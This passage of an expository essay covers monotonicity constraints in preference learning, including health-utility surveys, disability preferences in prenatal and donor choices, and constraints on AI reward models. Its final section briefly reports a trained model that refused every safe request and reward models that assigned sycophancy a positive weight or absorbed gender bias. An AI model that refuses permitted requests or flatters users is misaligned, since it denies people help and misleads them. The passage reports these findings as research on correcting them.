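The design makes the size of the benefit hard to judge. To get more data from each answer, Restificar and colleagues added random durations above and below it, reasoning that a patient who is indifferent between the gamble and 14 years for certain would take 15 years over the gamble but not 13. When a test duration falls outside the gamble's range, one option dominates the other, and the network with rules can choose correctly without learning anything about the patient. Some of the gain may also have come from that network's built-in comparison nodes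 rather than its rules, since the plain network had only three general-purpose hidden nodes and had to learn how to compare durations.

The risk rules did best, but Restificar and colleagues scored them only on patients whose answers showed a consistent liking for risk, while they scored the other two networks on all patients. The result shows how useful the rules are for people they fit. It doesn't show how useful they would be in a clinic, because an adviser meeting a new patient would not have the answers needed to tell whether the rules fit.

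### Penalties, artificial examples and slopes

Another approach is to turn a constraint into extra training data. Abu-Mostafa (1992), in *A Method for Learning from Hints*, defines a hint as any property that the function is known to have. For monotonicity, the program generates pairs of inputs in which x′ should score at least as high as x. If the current function g puts a pair in the wrong order, the error is (g(x) − g(x′))². Otherwise it is zero. These pairs don't need human labels, so the program can generate any number of them, and it can emphasise a hint by using more. Abu-Mostafa says that building a property directly into the model, where feasible, gives the full benefit of the hint.

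Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996), in *Monotonicity Hints*, derive the penalty from a prior. They assume that the probability of a function falls exponentially with its average violation, so no function is impossible. They tried this on two prediction problems, neither of them about preferences. One was whether credit card applicants would default, and the other was how much liver patients drank, given their blood tests. The table gives averages over 200 random splits of the data:

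| Method | Credit: wrong predictions | Drinking: squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 23.7% | 0.873 |
| Network | 24.6% | 0.920 |
| Network, stopped early | 23.4% | 0.871 |
| Network with hints | 21.8% | 0.830 |

The hints reduced the average violation by a factor of more than 200 but did not eliminate it. Sill and Abu-Mostafa say that hints may be worth using even if the true function is only roughly monotone, because the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias. The credit features were confidential, so the researchers didn't know what most of them meant and inferred the direction of each one's effect from a linear model fitted to the training data. The gain therefore came from assuming that each feature had a consistent direction, without knowing in advance what it was.

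Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2023) applied a similar penalty to real choices in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models*. They used 7,778 answers from a Swiss survey about travelling by car, train or a proposed high-speed line. The 18 constraints required that making one option slower or more expensive never made people more likely to choose it or less likely to choose the others. The penalty lowered accuracy on new answers by at most 1.6 percentage points. The artificial pairs can also cover prices and times that the survey never offered, where the data can't correct a network's mistakes.

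Sill and Abu-Mostafa's derivation adds up the errors on real examples, so with enough examples they outweigh a fixed penalty. Many programs average the errors instead, which keeps the balance between data and penalty the same however much data arrives. In the pain example, a penalty with the same weight as the average error would keep the estimate at −0.025, halfway between the truth and the constraint.

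In a Gaussian process, imaginary observations of rising utility also act as a soft constraint. *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (2018) gives the usual formula for the probability of such an observation:

Φ(slope/η),

where η sets the strictness. With η = 0.1, a slope of −0.1 has a probability of 0.16, so the learner considers it unlikely but possible. With η = 0.01, the probability is practically zero. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) uses this method for utility functions learned from pairwise comparisons. The number of imaginary observations matters as much as η does. Twenty of them along a stretch with a slope of −0.1 have a joint probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, so a constraint that looks lenient at each point can be almost hard overall.

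### Recent comparisons with hard constraints

Most recent work uses penalties for a different purpose. The designer is sure of the constraint and wants the network to obey it, and the penalty is just a convenient way to train. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, tested how well this works on a curve that rises except for a slight dip in the middle. Each method had 100 noisy observations, and the researchers repeated the training 100 times:

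| Method | Average error on the observations | Share of points where the curve falls | Runs with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.078 | 24% | 0 |
| Penalty | 0.092 | 0.6% | 2 |
| Penalty with a separate adaptive weight at each point | 0.093 | 0.5% | 73 |
| Second network that supplies valid slopes to copy | 0.096 | 0 | 100 |
| Monotone by design | 0.085 | 0 | 100 |

The network that was monotone by design fitted the observations better than all three soft methods and never violated the constraint. Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the violations that remained under the ordinary penalty to how the penalty works. It has no effect where the curve is already rising, so later training steps can push the curve back into violation. The remaining violations are therefore not evidence that the assumption was false, but they do make a penalty a poor choice for a designer who wants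 a guarantee.

In some settings, the guarantee is essential. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, considers a credit score unacceptable if it ever falls when a borrower's risk exposure rises, however accurate the score is. Tan also notes that the violations left by a penalty are hard to audit because they depend on the input.

Hard constraints often worsen predictions only slightly in credit scoring. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared tree ensembles with and without monotonicity constraints on five public datasets, measuring the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. On large datasets, the constraints typically lowered this chance by less than 0.2%. The largest drops, up to 2.9%, were on smaller datasets with many constrained features. One would expect the opposite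 if the constraints were true, because true constraints help most when data are scarce. Perhaps some of the constraints were false, or the tree-building method was stricter than monotonicity requires.

Using no constraints at all is also risky. *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice* (2026) examines large pretrained models that predict people's choices from tables of data, and finds violations of monotonicity in up to half of the test cases. As a compromise, the paper proposes fitting a utility function with hard constraints, freezing it, and then adding a correction based on the large model's predictions.

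### Testing a constraint first

The simplest test is to ask people. Designers of choice surveys often include a question in which one option dominates the other. In *Informing a target product profile for rapid tests*, for example, African healthcare workers made six choices between hypothetical hepatitis B tests, plus a seventh in which one test was better on price, speed and both measures of accuracy.

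The share of people who chose the worse option varied widely between studies. It was 3% (8 of 274 people) in *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 9% of 161 people in *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, and 19.8% of about 1,000 people in *Effects of financial incentives on motivating physical activity among older adults*. Someone who answers at random chooses the worse option half the time, so if guessing explains every such choice, about 6%, 18% and 40% of people were guessing.

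A person can fail through carelessness without preferring the worse option. One person in the first survey chose the more expensive programme and gave the reason "costs less". Asking for reasons, or repeating the question later, helps to separate careless people from real exceptions. The third survey excluded everyone who failed. This avoids guessing who was careless, but it also removes any real exceptions, so the remaining data can't count as evidence for the constraint.

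Some systematic violations do not reflect preferences. Mellers (1995) describes people who paid more to avoid a gamble with a 95% chance of losing $96 and otherwise no loss than to avoid one with the same chance of losing $96 and otherwise a loss of $24, although the second gamble is plainly worse. Financial incentives did not remove the effect, yet people did not defend their answers when interviewed afterwards. A hard constraint is better here because, with a soft one, the model would gradually learn the mistake as a preference, and more answers of the same kind would make the error worse.

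Statistically testing a constraint on one person's answers is rarely practical. For the patient who prefers moderate pain by 0.05, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 25 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the violation. By then, the hard constraint has multiplied the squared error by six. *Kernel-Based Nonparametric Tests For Shape Constraints* (2025), which develops tests for whole curves, also points out that failing to reject a constraint does not establish that it holds, and that a test on a grid of points can miss violations between them.

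With data from many people, a designer can fit models with and without the constraint and compare how well they explain the data. *Automatic monotonicity detection for Gaussian Processes* (2016) is based on this idea. Koklev's study also checks the constraints by deliberately imposing them in the wrong direction. If accuracy hardly changes, the data contain little evidence about the direction, and the constraint rests on background knowledge alone. Neither check can identify which individuals are exceptions, but a survey that asks for reasons can estimate how common they are. If 5% of earlier patients had a considered preference for moderate pain without the nausea, a learner could start the next interview at odds of 19 to 1 against this preference instead of treating it as impossible.

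## Is the healthier outcome always preferred?

A designer who starts an interview at odds of 19 to 1 needs some reason to think that exceptions are that rare, and a designer who imposes a hard constraint needs a reason to think there are none. For the healthy-baby assumption, the usual reason is that it seems obvious. Spelled out for one particular woman, the argument is:

1. The two outcomes differ only in health.
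2. She counts the difference in health as an improvement.
3. Her answers express that preference.
4. The learner may therefore impose the constraint on her.

The third premise is odd. A constraint can reduce the number of questions she needs to be asked, whatever she would have answered, but it changes an estimate only when her answers violate it. In that case, either her answers don't express her preference or she doesn't have the preference that the constraint assumes. The argument therefore also needs a way to tell a mistaken answer from an unusual preference.

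Chajewska and colleagues' assumption that the healthier outcome is preferred covers only "a woman seeking advice on the choice of diagnostic tests". The women in their database came from a counselling session at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. According to Chajewska and Koller, the session was for women who had not yet decided which test to have or, in some cases, whether to have one. Women who had already declined testing because they would welcome any child probably did not attend.

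This restriction makes the assumption more likely to hold but doesn't guarantee it, because people want tests for different reasons. One of the four plans in the study suited a woman who was very afraid of aborting a healthy fetus and placed a very high value on knowing early whether the condition was present. Another woman might want a test so that she has time to prepare. Chajewska and colleagues also expected a woman with a very negative or very positive attitude to having a disabled child might have the same best plan at every age. They don't say how many women had a very positive attitude.

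### Outcomes that differ in more than health

Two outcomes in the prenatal model can match on every attribute except the status of the fetus and still differ in things the model leaves out.

The model has no attribute for which child is born. The extra chromosome that causes Down's syndrome is nearly always present from conception, so a woman who ends an affected pregnancy and conceives again has a different child, not the same child in better health. The model also leaves out her family circumstances. She may already have a child with Down's syndrome, or worry about who will care for a disabled child after her death. Neither consideration is about the baby's health, but either could change how she compares the two births.

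A designer can repair the first premise by adding attributes. Suppose a deaf couple assigns 0.05 more utility to a birth if the child can hear and 0.15 more if the child fully shares their language and community. If they expect only a deaf child to share these fully, they prefer a deaf child by 0.10. This preference violates monotonicity if hearing is the model's only attribute, but not if the model includes both attributes, because each outcome is then better on one attribute and neither dominates.

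As the list of attributes that must match grows, fewer of the outcomes people face differ only in health, so the constraint applies to fewer comparisons. With a shorter list, the constraint applies to more comparisons, but the designer then assumes that health outweighs whatever the list leaves out.

Two outcomes that differ only in health need not differ in well-being. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* gives the example of losing the use of one's legs. Other things being equal, this makes a person less healthy, but it may not make them less well off.

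### People who live with the condition

People who have a condition usually rate it higher than people who only imagine it. *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?* (Peeters, Ranchor and colleagues, 2010) reports this as the general pattern for health utilities, and Chajewska and Koller wanted to build the same effect into their model of the prenatal data. A related finding is the "disability paradox", a term from 1999 work by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, who interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* cites this figure alongside a study in which over 70% of stroke survivors rated their own health as good or excellent, although most had some remaining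 disability.

These findings are weaker evidence against the second premise than they may appear. Suppose the public gives a condition a utility of 0.5, and people who have it give it 0.7. If both groups give full health a utility of 1, both satisfy the constraint. The gap shows that healthy people overestimate how bad the condition is, but monotonicity concerns only whether it is worse than full health. Someone can also have an excellent quality of life and still take a cure. Only a person who refuses the cure or is indifferent to it counts against the constraint, and indifference violates only the strict version.

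The gap does matter for constraints stronger than monotonicity. A constraint on trade-offs, such as a minimum number of years people would give up to avoid a condition, could hold for the public but not for most patients. A prior built from the answers of people who have never had the condition would also start with too low a utility for people who have.

Researchers have several explanations for the gap, with different implications for a learner:

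- **People use the scale differently.** A patient who rates their health at 7 out of 10 may be comparing themselves with others of the same age. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* cites research suggesting that this can't be the main explanation.
- **Healthy people focus on what would change.** When they imagine a disability, they think about the activities they would lose and forget the parts of life that would stay the same.
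- **Healthy people underestimate adaptation.** *Adaptation and illness severity* describes adaptation as a change in a person's attitude to a condition, or way of handling it, while the condition itself stays the same.
- **Illness changes how other things feel.** *Whom should we ask?*, a review of arguments about whose ratings to use, quotes the example of a patient with multiple sclerosis who finds that minor daily frustrations no longer upset her much.

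If the gap were only a matter of scale, a learner could ignore it by relying on choices instead of ratings. But healthy people may be bad at predicting their own reactions. A woman's answers could then accurately express what she wants now and still poorly predict how she would feel about her life with a disabled child. A background constraint cannot correct this, because it matches the forecast that may be wrong.

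A learner also can't simply trust the people who have adapted, because some forms of adaptation involve new skills or a better understanding of what matters, but others involve denial of the problem or lower expectations. Peeters and colleagues noted in 2010 that researchers often attributed patients' higher utilities to adaptation, but that nobody had yet investigated this in patients.

### Parents who hope for a deaf child

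Some people have the opposite preference. Sharon Duchesneau and Candace McCullough, a deaf couple in the United States, became widely known in 2002 for choosing a sperm donor from a family with several generations of deafness. They said they would have welcomed a hearing child but hoped for a deaf one. Many deaf people who sign regard deafness as membership of a community with its own language, rather than as an illness.

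Deaf identity does not seem to depend much on medical information. *Impact of Genetic Counseling and Connexin-26 and Connexin-30 Testing on Deaf Identity* followed 209 deaf adults who had genetic tests for two common causes of deafness. The researchers found no evidence that the results changed participants' deaf identity over the following six months, although the study was large enough to detect a moderate change. They did not ask participants whether they would prefer a deaf child, so the study doesn't show how common that preference is.

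The damage a false constraint would do depends on what the person can choose. Suppose a pregnant woman gives the birth of an unaffected baby a utility of 0.90, the birth of a baby with Down's syndrome 0.94 and a miscarriage 0.60. If the estimates are equally accurate, a hard constraint replaces the utilities of the two births with their average, 0.92. If she would continue the pregnancy whatever the test result and doesn't value early knowledge for its own sake, the adviser still correctly recommends no test, because a test would only add a risk of miscarriage. None of her options changes whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, so the order of the two births doesn't by itself determine the recommendation.

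A couple choosing a donor or an embryo can affect whether their child is deaf. If they assign a utility of 0.94 to having a deaf child and 0.90 to having a hearing child, pooling makes the adviser indifferent between the two, even though the couple prefers a deaf child. A Bayesian learner with the same hard constraint would do worse, because its average utility for a hearing child is always higher. It would recommend the wrong option however often the couple repeated their answer. Assuming that the healthier outcome is preferred can therefore be nearly harmless in a program about prenatal tests but badly wrong in one about choosing embryos.

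### When more years are worse

Many people would not want to live longer in a very poor state of health, even though a constraint favoring longer survival seems safer than one favoring better health. The evidence comes from time trade-off interviews, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a worse state. If someone considers seven healthy years equal to ten years in the worse state, that state's utility is 7/10 = 0.7.

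For states that people consider worse than being dead, interviewers need a different question. Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues (2017), in *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, describe the standard version. The respondent compares x years in full health with ten years in full health followed by ten years in the poor state. The utility is

x/10 − 1.

Someone who is indifferent at x = 6 gives the state a utility of −0.4. This person would give up four healthy years to avoid ten extra years in the poor state.

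*Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off* (Ludwig, Graf von der Schulenburg and Greiner, 2017), an exploratory German study, found that more than 60% of respondents rated at least one health state worse than dead. The lowest value the method can record is −1, for someone who would give up all ten healthy years. In the data behind England's 2018 values, published in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, 4.3% of answers were −1.

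Whether longer survival is better therefore depends on the state of health. If each year in a state is worth −0.4, four years are worth −1.6 and twenty years are worth −8, so the shorter survival is better. Under the dominance rules that Restificar and colleagues gave their network, more years are always better, which would be wrong for a patient in such a state. A better rule is that more years are at least as good if the patient considers the state better than being dead.

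A conditional rule of this kind can still fail. A patient may want to live in a poor state until a grandchild is born, but not for years afterwards. Researchers call the longest time someone would want to spend in such a state the maximal endurable time. Utility rises with survival up to that point and falls after it. A question about ten years alone can't reveal this pattern, because someone who would welcome two years in the state but dread ten gives the same kind of answer as someone who would not want any.

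The scale in the prenatal study also excludes these preferences, because it sets the woman's death at 0 and allows nothing below it. The German answers show that death is not always a safe choice for the bottom of a scale. But they were about the respondents' own health, so they don't show that any woman considered one of the prenatal outcomes worse than her own death.

### Mere difference or harm

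Philosophers disagree about whether disability makes people worse off. Elizabeth Barnes argues that a physical disability is a "mere difference", meaning that it makes a person unlike the majority but doesn't by itself make their life go worse overall. Barnes accepts that a disability can have bad aspects, such as pain or lost opportunities, and can be bad overall for a particular person. In Barnes's view, whether it is good or bad for someone depends on the rest of their life and on how other people treat them.

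On the opposing view, disability would still be harmful in a society without prejudice and with every reasonable accommodation. John Harris, for example, defines a disability as a harmful condition that a person has a strong rational preference not to be in.

Much of the dispute is about what disabled people say about their own lives. Supporters of the mere-difference view point out that many disabled people report happy lives, and that the non-disabled majority has little idea what those lives are like. Their opponents reply that people learn to be content with what they can't change. This is true of some people, but the argument is dangerous without further evidence, because anyone could use it to dismiss any report of happiness they found surprising. A critic needs independent evidence that a particular person's contentment comes from denial or low expectations.

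Another objection is that if deafness were a mere difference, deafening a hearing baby would be acceptable. Barnes replies that it can be wrong to change someone drastically without their consent, even if the new condition is no worse. This reason does not apply to choosing a deaf donor, since nobody goes from hearing to deaf. The mere-difference view therefore supports the couple's choice much more than it supports deafening a child. It applies less directly to Down's syndrome, because Barnes defends it only for physical disabilities.

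A designer can try to stay out of this debate by replying that the constraint describes one user's preferences and does not rank lives. This is largely right, because whether disability is a mere difference or a disadvantage doesn't establish what a particular user wants. A woman who believes it is a mere difference can still prefer a child who won't face discrimination, and a deaf couple who believe that deafness is a disadvantage can still prefer a child who shares their language.

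But the reply works much better for a soft constraint than for a hard one. If the constraint only describes the user, she should be able to correct it. Under a hard constraint, the program keeps its ranking whatever she answers, so it is no longer describing her. The designer has also decided which preferences users can express, and a woman whose preference is missing could reasonably see that as a judgement about her or her child.

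### Answers that rank the worse state higher

The best evidence on the third premise comes from surveys that use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels for each dimension, from no problems to extreme problems, which gives 3,125 possible states. Health agencies use average ratings of these states to judge whether treatments are worth their cost. Because the levels are ordered, researchers can check how often people rate one state above another that is better on at least one dimension and worse on none.

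They find that it happens often. Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020), in *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*, audited the interviews behind the English values. Yang and colleagues studied similar interviews in five Chinese cities, and Lamers, Stalmeier and colleagues (2006), in *Inconsistencies in TTO and VAS values for EQ-5D health states*, studied an older version of the questionnaire in the Netherlands. The table covers the time trade-off answers:

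| Study | States rated by each person | What counted as a violation | People with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamers and colleagues | 17 | A worse state rated higher | 89% |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | A worse state rated higher | 44% |
| Hernandez Alava and colleagues | 10 | A worse state rated the same or higher | 92% |
| Hernandez Alava and colleagues | 10 | The worst possible state rated above another state | 29% |

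The share of people who violate monotonicity depends heavily on how a violation is defined. In England, 67% of people rated at least one other state no higher than the worst possible one, but more than half of them only gave ties, which weak monotonicity allows. The ties may also reflect the wording of the descriptions, since Hernandez Alava and colleagues mention concerns that "severe" and "extreme", the labels for the two most serious levels, are ambiguous in English.

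The shares also depend on how many chances each respondent has to make an error. Every English respondent rated the worst state and nine better ones. If errors were independent, an error rate of just under 4% in each of those nine comparisons would produce the 29%. They are not independent, because one careless rating of the worst state can produce several violations at once. In earlier pilot interviews in England and the Netherlands, whose design included few dominated pairs, *One-to-one versus group setting for conducting computer-assisted TTO studies* found violations by fewer than 4% of respondents.

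Most of these violations are probably mistakes. The Chinese study gives the clearest evidence, because the rate of violations depended on the interviewer. Respondents who saw one of the other 19 interviewers were about seven times as likely to have serious violations as those who saw a typical interviewer. Serious violations also became less common as interviewers gained experience, which can't affect a respondent's real preference about pain.

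Asking people whether they found the task difficult doesn't identify the mistakes. In England, people who reported difficulty gave fewer problematic answers. Hernandez Alava and colleagues suggest that these were the people who took the task seriously.

### Excluding people, or constraining the model

The most common remedy is to exclude people whose answers look wrong, but analysts don't agree on what "wrong" means. The English team removed the 6.1% who rated the worst state no lower than the mildest one. According to *In search of a ‘pan-European value set’; application for EQ-5D-3L*, the Spanish, Polish and Portuguese teams removed people only if a violation was larger than 0.5. *Exclusion Criteria in National Health State Valuation Studies* (Engel, Bansback and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 76 analyses, which excluded between 0% and 65% of their respondents.

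Excluding people who commit violations sometimes makes little difference to averages. Lamers and colleagues removed the 9% of people with the most violations, and the estimated values did not change significantly. *Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease*, on a rare inherited disease, tried seven exclusion rules, and the average ratings stayed in the same order under all of them.

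In *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis*, however, excluding the third of patients who gave inconsistent answers changed the conclusion. Extra physiotherapy or an extra inhaled medicine did not significantly lower the average rating across all patients, but it did among those who answered consistently.

This result is hard to interpret, because selecting people whose answers follow an order can create the order. Suppose extra physiotherapy makes no difference to anyone, and the difference between each person's two ratings has a typical error of 0.1. The average difference is about zero across everyone, but it becomes 0.08 if the analyst keeps only people who rated the lighter treatment higher. The consistent patients may have understood the task better, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from that rather than from the selection.

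Exclusion also changes whose preferences count. Engel and colleagues found that excluded respondents were more likely to be older, less educated and less healthy. Less healthy people have experience of poor health, so the rule may remove some real exceptions along with the mistakes. Devlin, Hansen and Kind (2002), in *Logical inconsistencies in survey respondents' health state valuations*, concluded from a New Zealand survey that no simple rule can settle whom to exclude, and that researchers should report how much their results depend on the choice.

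Constraining the model keeps everyone in the data. The English team set the utility lost at each step down in health to b², which can't be negative. This guarantees monotonicity, but b = 0.3 and b = −0.3 both give a loss of 0.09, so the data can't determine the sign of b. The program estimated the model by taking many random steps through possible values, and it kept jumping between positive and negative ones. Hernandez Alava and colleagues found that the estimates never settled down, partly for this reason, and that running the program for longer didn't help. The sign problem came from how the team wrote the constraint, not from monotonicity itself. A designer could avoid it by allowing only nonnegative values of b.

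NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, declined to recommend these values because of problems with the data and the model, and asked for a new study. Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) report that study, based on 1,200 interviews, in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*. They left out ratings that participants said they would reconsider, rather than relying only on analysts' judgement about which answers were wrong. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a notice from the ABPI, the British drug industry's trade association.

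*Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set* found that the new values are fully monotone, meaning that utility doesn't rise in any of the 12,500 cases where one dimension gets worse by one level and the others stay the same. Under one method of converting values from the older questionnaire, it rose in 11.4% of them. This is little evidence about individuals, though. If 95% of people prefer the healthier of two states by 0.1 and the other 5% prefer the less healthy one by 0.1, the average still favours the healthier state by 0.09. An agency that needs one set of values for a whole country can reasonably require monotonicity, but an adviser can't infer from those values that a particular patient's preferences are monotone.

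### Who sets the constraint

Health agencies differ in whose ratings they use. NICE uses the general public's, while the Swedish agency that decides on drug subsidies has preferred those of people who have the condition. The choice affects a treatment's estimated benefit, in ways patients may not welcome. A treatment that restores full health for ten years gains the equivalent of five healthy years if the untreated condition has a utility of 0.5, but only three if it has a utility of 0.7. *Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs* makes the general point that patients' higher ratings can make a treatment look less valuable.

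Professionals are an obvious source of background knowledge, but their views vary with their work. *Views of healthcare professionals on the inclusion of genes* reports a survey on whether to add inherited deafness to the conditions that couples can be screened for before having children. In the survey, 67% of staff at hearing clinics and genetics services were in favour, compared with 44% of general practitioners. An adviser to one person doesn't need a single answer for everyone, so there is less reason to let either group decide. Most of those surveyed also thought that couples would want to know their chances of having a deaf child. They may be right, but a couple could want to know because they hope for a deaf child.

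Professionals, past patients and surveys can help estimate how common a preference is, so they are good sources for a soft constraint. They cannot establish that a particular user has the preference, but the user usually can.

The simplest solution is to ask each woman whether the healthy-baby assumption holds for her. The inequalities based on this assumption replace 18 answers, so if she confirms it in one answer, the learner still saves 17. But she may confirm it without having thought of cases where it might fail, so the program should check at least one of them.

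The wording of the question matters because people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. Hernandez Alava and colleagues suspect that this affected their own evidence on how difficult respondents found the task. About 10% reported serious difficulty when asked to agree that something was easy, and over half did when asked to agree that something was difficult, although the questions were also about different parts of the task. "Most women would prefer a healthy baby. Would you?" is therefore a poor question. It would be better to ask a woman which birth she would prefer, with "no preference" as an option.

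An adviser can also show people their answers afterwards and let them withdraw any that look wrong. When Ludwig and colleagues tried this in Germany, 40 of 100 respondents withdrew at least one answer, and together they withdrew 6.7% of all answers. Chajewska and Koller suggested a narrower version, in which the program asks extra questions only of people with unusual utilities, to check for errors. This saves time, but a woman with an unusual preference has to defend it and may give it up under pressure, while typical answers given by mistake go unchecked. Asking again about a few typical answers as well would reduce the pressure and catch some of those mistakes.

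Some pregnant women would also find it distressing to be asked whether they would prefer a baby without Down's syndrome, especially if they already have a child with the condition. None of a pregnant woman's options lets her choose between the birth of a baby with Down's syndrome and the birth of one without it, so a program that advises her on tests could often leave out both the question and the constraint, and instead ask how each birth compares with a miscarriage or a termination.

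## Constraints on the reward models of AI systems

A program that advises one person can ask whether a constraint holds for that person. The developers of a language model usually can't do this, because they train one model for all its future users. They rely on a reward model, which scores the system's responses, and training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. In effect, each response to a request is an outcome and the reward model is a utility function. Background knowledge about good responses can constrain this function, but a response doesn't come with a list of attributes the way a flight comes with a price and a duration.

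### Fitting scores to comparisons

Annotators read two responses to the same request and say which is better. To turn their answers into scores, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b depends on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b))).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices, taken together, as probable as possible.

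As with utilities from standard gambles, the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. But a standard gamble measures how strongly one person prefers an outcome, whereas the Bradley–Terry model infers strength of preference, and so the gaps between scores, from how consistently people choose. If every annotator thinks a is slightly better than b, the data are the same as if every annotator found b appalling.

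### An order taken from a written policy

One way to add background knowledge to a reward model is to write down which responses are better and generate comparisons from those rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes an early system of this kind at OpenAI. Its written policy sorts requests into those the model should answer, those it should refuse briefly, and those about self-harm that it should decline with sympathy. When the model should refuse briefly, the best response is a short apology and a statement that it can't help. A refusal that scolds the user is worse, and a response with the forbidden content is worst.

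The system turns this policy into a reward in four steps:

1. A language model writes four responses of different quality to each of about 6,700 requests. For a request that calls for a brief refusal, these are one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content.
2. A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each of several short statements is true of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language".
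3. A program fits a weight to each of these probabilities. The total reward is their weighted sum plus the score from an existing reward model, which OpenAI had trained only on helpfulness.
4. The total reward is then used to train the language model.

In the third step, the program minimises

max(0, 1 + reward of the worse response − reward of the better response),

averaged over all pairs that the policy ranks. If the better response has a reward of 2.0 and the worse one 1.4, the pair adds 0.4. Like Abu-Mostafa's hints, these are artificial pairs whose order the designer already knows. They impose a soft constraint, since nothing guarantees that every pair ends up in the right order.

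Researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand, and used those to improve the grader's instructions rather than to learn anyone's preferences. For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained another model with safety data from experienced annotators, who had rated four responses to each request. Members of the research team then judged the trained models without knowing which was which:

| Training data | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
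|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and the policy's rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so a model can't get a high score by refusing everything. In a separate test on a smaller model, using the rules gave an F1 score of 94.1. Using all the human ratings gave 85.7, and using the ratings for only 518 responses gave 81.5.

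Since the rules also beat the full set of human ratings, the amount of human data can't fully explain their advantage. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on the human ratings refused every safe request in their evaluation. Annotators had included a bad refusal for only a third of the safe requests, so the reward model had seen far more good refusals than bad ones. The researchers added bad refusals by hand and retrained the model, and the results above come from the retrained model. A better-balanced set of ratings might have narrowed the gap further. The test on the smaller model was also graded automatically with the same statements used in training, which may have favoured the rules.

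The method suits refusals because the policy can specify exactly what a good refusal contains. Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay.

### Rubrics and signed weights

A rubric is a list of qualities that a grader scores separately. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a language model to convert Anthropic's published constitution, a long document about how its Claude models should behave, into a rubric of 329 items, such as overstating certainty or facilitating harm. The reward is a weighted sum of the item scores, so it is a linear utility function.

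The researchers used 89 of the items, mostly ones whose scores varied enough in their experiments to be informative. They worked with three open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored the responses, and also ranked them after reading the constitution. The researchers then fitted the weights to about 800 of these rankings, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. This fitting used no human comparisons.

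In a second version, they added a hard constraint that desirable qualities have weights of at least zero and undesirable ones weights of at most zero. They left two items about political arguments unconstrained. By the earlier count for linear utilities, knowing the signs of 87 weights gives at most as much information as 87 yes-or-no answers.

The constraint seems to have done little damage to the rankings. On requests where helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm, Gaebler and colleagues compared the rankings with those of five conventional reward models, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. With the constraint, the correlations were between 0.69 and 0.91 for Gemma and Qwen, and between 0.37 and 0.50 for GPT-OSS. The correlations without the constraint were similar. However, these correlations measure agreement rather than accuracy, and the conventional models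 may themselves have learned undesirable preferences.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, but the unconstrained fit to Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight. A sign constraint rules that out but still allows a weight of zero, which doesn't discourage sycophancy, so the researchers also tried penalties that they set by hand. They measured how much a model's rating of a text changed when the user claimed to like it rather than dislike it. Larger penalties substantially reduced this difference in all three models, including for a type of text that they had left out of training.

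In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues corrupted the rankings of job recommendations to increasingly favour gender stereotypes. Models trained with conventional reward models picked up the bias, while models trained with the rubric changed little, with or without the sign constraint. The rubric has an item for treating men and women differently, but none for which of them benefits, so the reward cannot directly favour stereotypes. The protection here came from the narrow hypothesis class rather than the signs of the weights. The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because its weights also had to fit the uncorrupted rankings from the other experiments, while the researchers retrained the conventional reward models only on the job recommendations.

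### Dominance between pieces of text

When a rubric has many items, one response almost never dominates another. If each of 89 yes-or-no items were true of a tenth of responses, independently of the others, one response would dominate the other in about one pair in 2,200. Real items overlap, which makes dominance more common, but many also vary more between responses, which makes it rarer. The sign constraint would therefore have little effect without the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum. In a monotone network with the same 89 inputs, the same constraint would leave the ranking of almost every pair undetermined.

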